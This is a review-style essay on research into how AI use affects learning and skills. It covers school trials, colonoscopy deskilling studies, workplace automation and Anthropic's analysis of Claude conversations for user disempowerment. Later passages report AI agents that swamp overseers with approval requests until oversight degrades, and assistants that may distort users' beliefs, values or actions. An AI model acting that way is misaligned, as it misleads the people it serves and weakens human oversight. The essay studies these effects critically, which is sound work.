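Researchers can avoid the problem of self-selection by assigning people different kinds of AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey who were practising mathematics. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's research magazine, one group used an ordinary chat interface built on GPT-4. Another used a version with safeguards, designed with input from teachers to give hints instead of answers. The rest had only traditional resources such as textbooks. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

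*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports that the open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, compared with pupils who had no AI. The 17% is a proportion of the comparison group's score, equal to roughly 5 percentage points. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well in the exam as pupils without AI.

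According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most pupils with the open chatbot simply asked it for the answer. Its answers were right only 51% of the time, and pupils copied the mistakes. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so practice scores would rise further, but pupils would not do any more of the thinking themselves.

Because pupils were randomly assigned to the guided tutor, the trial shows that the design of an AI can affect what people learn from it. It does not show which part of the design mattered, because the tutor both withheld answers and drew on the teachers' knowledge of the problems. Pupils with the tutor more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than pupils with a textbook. A school that judged the two products by practice scores would have considered both successful.

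### Trials in which AI helped

Other trials have found that people learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half the rooms were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of them did, mostly ChatGPT. The students then took a test without AI. A week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

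On the first test, students in the AI rooms scored about 7 percentage points higher on average than the other students, who averaged 56%. A week later they scored about 4 points higher than the others, who averaged 50%, though a gap that size could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Graders who did not know which students had used AI also rated the AI group's unaided second essays somewhat higher. Some students in the AI rooms broke the rules during the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the early gain, but nobody did so on the test a week later.

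AI may have helped here because students could not use it to finish early and leave. Both groups spent about 33 minutes studying. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and looking things up, and they most often asked ChatGPT to explain something. The trial therefore measures how much students learn from half an hour with AI, but not whether they would study that long if they could stop once the essay was done.

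Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 14 earlier trials in which students took a test without AI and a comparison group had no AI at all. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, a measure based on how widely scores are spread. That would move an average student ahead of about 8% of the others. The average includes the loss with Bastani and colleagues' open chatbot, as well as these results:

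- In Sierra Leone, in a trial with 1,423 pupils, classes that used Google's Gemini in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks gained 0.26 standard deviations compared with classes taught as usual.
- In Nigeria, secondary pupils who practised English with a chatbot, guided by teachers, gained 0.21 on their ordinary school exam.
- At a university in Munich, programming students did better on an exercise with either ChatGPT or a guided tutor but learned no more than students without AI.
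- In Nottingham, students learning Esperanto with ChatGPT did no better or worse in the exam than students without it.

The average combines open chatbots with guided tutors and teacher-led lessons, so it does not predict how much a pupil will learn from using AI alone on a phone. It also leaves out trials on working adults, including Shen and Tamkin's. Journals may also prefer positive results, and Fan cites a review of AI in mathematics teaching that found signs of substantial publication bias. Still, these trials show that using AI does not always make people learn less.

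Weaker students may gain the most from AI help. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports a physics trial in China in which AI hints on homework had no significant effect overall but raised the exam scores of the weakest third by 0.67 standard deviations. However, recommended exercises with ordinary workbook explanations had a similar estimated effect on that group, so the extra exercises may have mattered more than the AI. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on the GRE, a test for entry to postgraduate study. That trial had no group that practised alone, so we can't tell how much either kind of tutor helped.

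### Steering people towards learning

If asking for explanations teaches people more than asking for answers, steering them towards explanations should raise their scores. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that had tried this, including Bastani and colleagues' comparison of the guided tutor with the open chatbot. Steering raised later scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In Nottingham, written advice on how to learn with ChatGPT led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results.

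In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), access to an AI assistant did not significantly change how well people did on a later test taken without it. Feedback that made people think about how they were working led them to leave fewer solutions to the assistant. It also raised their odds of answering a test question correctly by about half, though the uncertainty range for that estimate just includes no effect.

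*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) tested something closer to judgement, the ability to tell whether evidence supports a health claim. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) gives an example of this skill: if a sports drink has helped trained athletes, the right conclusion is that its effect on people who rarely exercise is still unknown. In the trial, 552 American adults practised on ten claims. Some saw the AI's verdict first, and others saw the evidence first, which should have made them think for themselves. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims alone. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the verdict first, and if anything did slightly worse.

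Fan explains that such results are hard to predict because researchers can control whether a chatbot gives hints or answers, but not whether a person thinks about them. Someone can click through hints without reading them, and someone else can study a full answer to see how it works. No trial in Fan's review randomly assigned who did the thinking, so the idea that this is what matters remains plausible but unproven.

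The clearest way to keep people thinking for themselves may be to have the AI comment on their work instead of doing it. Fan describes a trial with 968 participants in which some practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and gave advice. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities measured, a very large effect. Graham could use an assistant this way to prepare for a difficult talk with his wife while still finding the words himself.

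### Essays and brain waves

The best-known study of AI and thinking is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions, with 18 using a chatbot, 18 a search engine and 18 neither. They used scalp recordings of electrical activity (EEG) to measure how closely signals from different parts of the brain were linked. These links were weakest in the chatbot users, who also found it hard to quote from the essays they had just written and felt less strongly that the essays were their own.

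In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped methods. Those who switched from the chatbot to writing alone showed weaker brain connectivity in some frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these participants were not fully engaged, and call the overall effect "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues calculate in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) that a study of this kind needs about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. With so few participants and so many comparisons between pairs of electrodes, some differences will appear by chance, and *Your Brain on ChatGPT* does not clearly explain how it corrected for this. It also reports the fourth session's quoting results in opposite directions in two places.

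The brain measurements are hard to interpret even if they are accurate. Stanković and colleagues point out that weaker links between signals can mean that people shifted their attention, changed strategy or felt less motivated. The chatbot group also had stronger links than the search-engine group in some frequency bands, which does not fit the simple view that more help means less thinking. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* also reported scientists' warnings against overinterpreting such a small experiment.

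The behaviour is easier to explain. People who let a chatbot write their sentences will struggle to quote them and will rightly feel that the essay is not really theirs. This is a reason to doubt that they learned much from writing it, but it does not show that they became worse at writing, or that their brains changed in a way that writing a few essays themselves would not reverse.

### Months later

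Most of these trials test people within minutes of using the AI. Liu and colleagues gave people 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot and tested them as soon as they lost access to it. Bastani and colleagues held their exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice. Nobody knows whether the people who skipped fraction problems were any less persistent the next day.

*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports the trial with the longest delay before testing, among those with a comparison group that studied without AI. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business students in Brazil to study a topic with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users scored 57.5% and the others 68.5%. The statistics imply that the analysis included only about 85 students, so the result could be misleading if different kinds of students dropped out of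 each group. A score after 45 days also cannot show whether the ChatGPT users learned less at first or forgot more later.

Follow-up practice may matter as much as a first lesson with AI. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had undergraduates attempt problems with AI help before being taught the material, then randomly assigned them to different kinds of follow-up practice for seven weeks. Whether the early gains lasted depended on how that practice was organised. But since everyone had used AI at the start, the trial cannot show how the students would have done without it.

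*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed people for far longer, but did not assign them at random. It used up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils, and compared changes in pupils' scores after they started using AI with changes among pupils who never did. After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and the time spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but scores in monthly exams taken without AI had fallen by 20%. The full loss on entrance exams, 18% for college and 24% for high school, appeared only after about two years.

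About four in five AI users finished their homework implausibly fast and got high marks, as if they had handed it to the AI. These pupils accounted for most of the learning loss, while those who spent as long on homework as pupils without AI lost little. This fits the trial by Contractor and Reyes, in which students with and without AI had the same amount of time and those with AI learned more. Together, these results suggest that AI harms pupils' learning mainly when they use it to stop working sooner.

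The size of the loss is a reason for caution. Measured in standard deviations, it is more than three times the loss that Bastani and colleagues found, even after adjusting for the way Strömberg and colleagues average subjects together. Strömberg and colleagues assume that AI users' scores would otherwise have changed in step with those of pupils who never used it. But a pupil who was losing interest in school might start using AI for that reason, and his marks would have dropped anyway. By the end, around 80% of pupils were using AI, so those who never did may have been unusual. The loss was also smaller for pupils who started later, perhaps because pupils or teachers had begun to adapt.

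If the two-year delay is real, even a good trial of a few weeks would miss much of the harm. Pupils who skip this year's algebra may find next year's physics harder, and so fall further behind without forgetting anything they knew.

The trials therefore show that AI can stop people learning something new, but can also help them learn. They give some evidence that people try less hard just after AI is taken away. They do not show that people lose skills they already have. *Verification Learning Theory* mentions a month-long study in which people became less accurate at judging new claims alone, but it had no comparison group, so harder claims or boredom could explain the decline. The doctors whose tumour detection fell after AI was introduced did already have the skill, but they were not randomly assigned to use AI.

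To test whether using AI makes people forget skills, researchers would need to give it to a random half of a group of skilled people for many months, and test everyone without it before and after. A hospital group that is introducing AI gradually could do this without permanently denying anyone a useful system. It could choose at random which departments get AI first, and have all its radiologists read the same set of old scans unaided every few months until the last department has it.

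## Studies and surveys of people at work

Four Polish clinics came close to running such a trial while studying a different question. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the clinics' records to examine whether experienced doctors found fewer growths without AI after getting used to working with it. This is the clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite for a six-point fall in tumour detection.

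Records like these are closer to the real question than a laboratory experiment is, because the doctors already had the skill, their patients depended on it, and the doctors worked with the AI for months. But a workplace changes in many ways at once, and most studies of working life don't randomly assign who gets the AI, so a fall in performance may have nothing to do with it.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

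In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. The AI system analyses the video and marks possible growths on the screen.

The clinics installed the system in late 2021 for a trial of whether AI improves cancer screening. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after it arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than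 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier.

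Alternating the days at random makes AI days comparable with other days once the system was in place. But the decline is a difference between autumn and winter, and the randomisation doesn't make those two groups alike. All four clinics installed the system within three weeks of each other, so there was no comparison group of doctors still working without it to show what would have happened anyway.

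Poland also suspended its national programme of screening colonoscopies on 1 January 2022, and the clinics gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists. They did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the three months before they introduced AI and 1,382, with and without AI, in the three months after. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier and more tired doctors might have found fewer growths. This explanation is less convincing because the count leaves out the screening examinations that had just stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown by much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did.

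A bigger problem with the suspension is that people from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the gap stayed about the same. But they adjusted for age only by splitting patients into two groups at age 60, and for more than a third of patients they had no record of why the doctor had ordered the examination.

The results from AI days are also hard to explain. Doctors using AI that winter found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than on days without it but less than the 28.4% they found in the autumn before it arrived, though that drop could be due to chance. Many randomised trials have found that AI raises detection, so one would expect a higher rate on AI days than in the autumn. The doctors may have become so much less careful that the AI could not make up for it, or the winter patients may have been healthier.

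Budzyń and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from the same numbers, that earlier trials may have overstated how useful AI is. If doctors who alternate between working with and without AI do worse than usual without it, those trials compared AI with doctors who were below their best. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in the trials' comparison groups had used AI.

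The fall was also very uneven. Detection rates fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose change could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, the five women account for about two thirds of the shortfall in detections. But the women had started with much higher rates, as had the clinics with the largest falls, and an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months whatever happens in between. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI affects women's skills more.

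The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the most dangerous growths, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. There is no sign that they missed more of them, but the numbers are too small to rule out a sizeable change.

### Forgetting how to look, or looking less hard

Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Despite the word "deskilling" in their title, Budzyń and colleagues give an explanation close to his. They think people who rely on a system become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes less when AI was marking the growths. A doctor used to waiting for a mark may search less when working without AI, even though she could find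 the adenoma if she tried.

The clinics could have checked part of this by timing how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. Zhou points out that the study has no data on these times. If inspections had become shorter, timing them might be enough to fix the problem.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the result as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for example to making sure the camera sees every fold of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the tool fails. They propose measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

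This is a sensible way to run a hospital, but too favourable a reading of the Polish data. If doctors had moved their attention to something more useful, they should have done better on AI days than before the AI arrived, and they didn't. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori wrote in reply to this and other letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the next step was a rigorous trial.

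### Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

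| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after they stopped using AI altogether as before they started. The Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, but they were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues think this may explain the difference. If so, the harm comes from a habit that fades once doctors stop using AI. That would be little help to a hospital that plans to keep its AI and needs doctors who can cope when it fails.

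The Norwegian finding of no deskilling is less reassuring than it sounds. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection, and Pedersen and colleagues report that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. People who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to come to depend on it. The study also had only six experienced doctors, so its margin of error includes a fall of roughly five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

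The less experienced doctors found more with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to keep that gain. After adjusting for differences in the patients seen in the last phase, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase. The two phases were nearly a year and a half apart on average, so the doctors might have improved with practice anyway, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

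A Japanese hospital provides a closer match to the Polish clinics, because it used AI in half its examination rooms while doctors worked without it in the others. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed detection there for three years and found no decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53 and notes that the study was not randomised. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which might hide some harm from AI, but the result is hard to reconcile with a loss of a fifth within three months.

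Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors in Poland who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better examinations than those who learned without it. The study followed only six doctors, so one gifted trainee could have produced the difference.

One study of doctors therefore shows a fall, while two larger ones don't. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the study by Budzyń and colleagues. It lists seasonal variation among the other possible causes.

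### Accountants without their software

The clearest account of people forgetting how to do their work is *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), which studied a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees. For more than ten years, its accountants had used a program, which was not AI, to keep track of fixed assets such as buildings and machines. The program automated nearly all the work of spreading each asset's cost over the years the company used it and reporting the results for tax. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that did not automate these tasks, and the accountants had to make the calculations themselves, usually in a spreadsheet.

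*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had forgotten how to carry out several routine tasks and could no longer do the work properly. They told researchers that the work was now cumbersome and that they thought mistakes were likely. Mistakes in tax reporting can be serious because the accountant can be held legally responsible for them.

This evidence comes from 18 interviews with 16 people, including two who worked for the program's supplier. In the first 13 interviews, only three people brought up the program, and two of those worked on fixed assets. Nobody had measured what the accountants could do before they began using the program, and they had reason to complain, since the change had given them a lot of tedious work. So the study cannot show how much they forgot. It does describe a company that took away its automation, which hardly ever happens when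 a system works.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same kind of case, explains how such a loss can build up. Someone who relies on a program becomes complacent. She stops following what it does, stops checking the results and lets her own knowledge lapse. As she understands less, she has to rely on the program more. One accountant told the researchers that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things."

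Staff and their managers may not notice this loss of skill while the program is running, because the accounts still come out right. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues object when a person remains accountable for work she no longer understands. Ruth would be in that position if she signed reports on scans she could not read. The researchers do not regard every lost skill as a problem. Few drivers of automatic cars, for example, need to change gears by hand.

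### Call-centre agents and Go players

AI has made some people better at their work. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, published in 2025 by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. The agents' company gradually introduced an AI that suggested replies during chats with customers. Agents with access to it solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and new and less skilled agents gained the most. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

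The AI sometimes broke down, which let the researchers see how agents performed without it. During these outages, agents who had been using it kept some of their gains. The less experienced agents had also begun to write more like the best ones. An outage is in some respects better than a planned test, because nobody has time to prepare for it. But the agents all worked for one company, and chats during an outage may differ from the rest.

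It is unclear why these agents learned something that the less experienced Norwegian doctors apparently did not. One possibility is that a suggested reply contains a lesson the agent can reuse, such as a polite way to refuse a refund. She also finds out straight away how the customer reacts. A mark on a screen shows the doctor where to look in this patient's bowel, but not which features revealed the growth. Tsipursky suggests something similar about feedback, but notes that nobody has tested it. The engineers who questioned the AI about its code and scored well on the quiz fit the same pattern, though there were very few of them.

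Professional players of the board game Go have been studied over a longer period. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and within a few years anyone could download a program stronger than any human. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a Go program to estimate how much each move helped or harmed the player's chance of winning. The professionals' moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves were better than the new moves of earlier years.

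Professionals must play without a program's help, so the study measures their own ability. It has no comparison group, because every professional could study with the new programs. Some of the improvement may come from memorised openings, and a program would tend to rate highly the moves that players learned from other programs. Still, it would be hard to argue that superhuman programs had made Go players worse at the game.

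Go players have a strong reason to learn from programs, because letting one choose their moves in a tournament would be cheating. Most workers can hand a task to a program and still be doing what their employer pays them for, as an accountant does when software calculates depreciation. Most jobs also lack a result as clear as winning or losing a game of Go.

### Why pilots still fly by hand

Airlines have faced this problem for decades. The autopilot controls most of a typical flight and disconnects when it cannot handle a situation, which leaves pilots in the same position as Bainbridge's plant operators. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and its autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died.

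In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. The agency had seen more errors in manual flying, and warned that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when an aircraft got into trouble. The alert was advisory, so airlines could decide how much practice was enough.

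Research suggests the regulators were right to worry, although flying by hand may not be the skill most at risk. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, including those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

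Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016), whose work Budzyń and colleagues cite as a parallel to their own, tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach to landing in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who made few landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice was closely related to performance. But pilots had not been assigned to routes at random, and the two groups differed in age and career as well as practice.

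Neither study tested whether the regulators' advice works. If Casner and colleagues are right about which skills fade, flying by hand on a clear day with every display working would preserve hand-flying skill, which fades less, but do little for a pilot's ability to work out what is happening when the displays are wrong. Pilots would need to practise that too, which is safer in a simulator. Airline pilots already take regular simulator checks and can lose their right to fly if they fail. Few doctors, accountants or engineers who work with AI face anything comparable, so their skills could decline for years without anyone measuring it.

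### What workers say about themselves

Surveys can cover many more occupations than tests can, but they depend on people knowing how AI affects them. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 people in jobs ranging from social work to programming for examples of how they used generative AI at work. Al-Sibai (2025), in *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*, reports that the participants supplied more than 900 examples and said how much critical thinking each had involved. People more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while people more confident in their own abilities reported thinking more.

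The headline goes further than the survey, which did not test the workers' skills. Measuring a change in skill would have required testing them at least twice. The passage Al-Sibai quotes about users left "atrophied and unprepared" restates Bainbridge's argument rather than reporting a survey result. Thinking less can also be sensible, for instance when an AI alphabetizes 40 addresses.

Lee and colleagues also describe a change in people's work, from carrying out tasks to overseeing a machine that carries them out. This change has gone furthest with AI agents, which work through many steps by themselves and ask a person to approve some of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that such oversight "degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, code and messages faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission. After the fiftieth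 request, people tend to approve without looking. They also stop doing the work that would teach them to recognise mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues add that companies often use people's responses to train the next version of a system, so careless approvals could reinforce the system's mistakes. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from small studies and programmers' accounts of their own experience. It proposes practical measures, such as pausing an agent at important points, rotating its supervisors and making sure they still do some of the work themselves.

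Lenharo reports a survey of US health-care workers, published in June 2026, in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they were concerned about losing skills through relying too much on AI. The fear is common among people who know the work well, but we can't tell from the survey how many have lost any skill. Many would have heard about the Polish study, which received wide coverage the year before, and people can worry about skills they still have. The Finnish accountants had the opposite problem, since they didn't realise what they had forgotten until the program was gone.

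Such answers are more useful as a reason to ask whether people feel able to refuse AI, for example if three quarters of physicians are uneasy about relying on it but do so anyway.

### How much choice workers have

The doctors in Poland did not choose when to use AI, because the system switched on and off according to the date. They could ignore its marks, but doing so is risky for a doctor. In the Science Media Centre's collection, Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, imagines a doctor who overrules an AI, turns out to be wrong and has to defend her decision. Agreeing with the AI may feel safer even when she doubts it, which is a form of structural pressure.

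Some employers have pressed staff more directly to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, published a memo telling staff that using AI was now "a baseline expectation". Teams that wanted to hire someone first had to show why AI could not do the job, and the company would ask about AI use in performance reviews. That August, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in an interview that he had given his engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools and had dismissed some who had no good reason for not doing so. Late in 2025 Meta told employees that, starting in 2026, their performance reviews would take into account the results they achieved with AI.

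As in Ruth's case, whether Armstrong's ultimatum was coercive depends on what an engineer is entitled to, but either way the engineer had little real choice. But these are technology companies whose leaders have strong views about AI, so their policies do not show what a typical hospital or accountancy firm demands.

Employees who are ordered to use AI can still think for themselves. An engineer at Coinbase could have the AI write a function, then read every line and rewrite half of it herself. Whether she does will depend on how much work her manager expects that week. A company that sets deadlines on the assumption that AI will double its output has in effect decided how much checking its staff can do, even if its policy is that they should check everything.

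In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates staff. About 90% of the American firms used at least one such program, as did 79% of firms in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The category is broad and includes programs that only draw up a rota. The survey also relied on managers, who are less able than their staff to say what it is like to work under such a program.

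Professionals who work with an algorithm may have little room to use their own judgement. naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long elderly patients would need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. In 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep actual stays within 1% of the prediction, and that staff who strayed from this target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said that the tool was only a guide and did not determine what the insurer would pay for.

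If STAT's account is right, a case manager could still judge that a patient with a broken hip needed another week, but she could not act on that judgement without risking her job. A test of her unaided performance would have shown no loss of skill, and practice sessions with the algorithm switched off would not have reduced that risk.

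## Records of real conversations with AI assistants

An employer may decide how much a case manager relies on an algorithm, but people decide for themselves whether to ask an assistant about their marriage. Records of private conversations are therefore better evidence of what people choose to delegate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025.

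### Three ways to go wrong about a forest

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not authentically hers, or acts against her values. (Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, happens to whole societies.)

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but come to think that economic needs should come first, without noticing that the assistant had pushed her towards that view. Or she might understand the situation and want to protect the forest, but be short of time, so she asks the assistant to write her public comment and sends one that does not express her position.

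Sharma and colleagues define values as lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, and they hold that people have to discover these for themselves. So even an assistant with excellent values could disempower Graham by telling him what should matter in his marriage.

They do not regard deference as disempowering in itself. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under someone else's authority. They consider it disempowering only if it leaves people with false beliefs, borrowed values or actions at odds with their own values. Deskilling is not necessarily disempowering either. A sailor who uses GPS and can no longer steer by the stars still knows where she is and can go where she likes. Losing the skill disempowers her only if she needed it to see her situation accurately, to sense what she cares about or to act on it. By that standard,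 Graham loses little when he forgets a route, but he might lose a lot if he could no longer find his own words for his wife.

This definition does not quite match autonomy. A person can hold a false belief and still govern himself. And someone who copied every decision from an AI assistant would not count as disempowered if its advice was accurate and matched his values, although on some accounts of autonomy he would have stopped governing himself.

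### How an AI sorted the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations for them. A small model discarded conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as requests for help with code, and those in which the user meant harm. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for each kind of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a personal crisis. AI models then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group. The quotations in these summaries illustrate what users said but are not their exact words.

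The ratings measure the potential for harm. A doctor could disempower a patient, even if she never does, because she controls which medicines he can get and much of what he understands about his illness. Similarly, if Claude agrees that Graham's wife is manipulating him, his beliefs become less accurate only if Claude is wrong. In conversations with moderate or severe potential, Opus also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

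The ratings are partly based on deference, although deference is harmless in itself under the definition. A user who hands over some significant decisions and keeps asking "what should I do" gets a moderate rating for actions, however good the advice is.

Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Severe cases are also rare, so even a low error rate could greatly distort their count. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, mistakes would account for about two thirds of the severe cases. Opus did make some mistakes, since a sizeable group of the conversations it flagged because users treated Claude as an authority showed the reverse,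 with users making Claude call *them* "Master".

### How often it happens

The table combines the rates in the paper with those in Anthropic's own summary of it. The middle column is approximate.

| What might be distorted | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 0.5% | None detected |
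| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.9% | 0.018% |

These are small percentages of a very large number. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. If people used it as they use Claude, about 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. About 48,000 would show signs that this had happened, and about 18,000 would show signs that someone had acted against their values. (The 48,000 are not a subset of the 76,000, because Opus looked for signs of harm in moderate cases too.)

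The rates also varied widely by topic. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of these had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Sharma and colleagues think they probably underestimated actual harm, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. This is a good reason to expect missed cases, but any false alarms would inflate the figures. Opus also has to classify a belief as true or false from the same one-sided account that Claude received. This is fairly easy when a user thinks his dead neighbour is stalking him, but much harder when the belief concerns what another person thinks or feels, the most common subject of potentially distorted beliefs.

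Finding no actual distortion of value judgements is not very reassuring, because a person whose values had shifted during a conversation would probably judge the result by their new values and see nothing to regret.

### Scripts, verdicts and permission

In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges. Claude supplied the wording and emojis and advised on timing ("wait 3-4 hours"). Users apparently sent the messages with little or no change, then came back to ask what to say next. Complete scripts like these were the most common way users delegated actions, and personal relationships were the most common subject.

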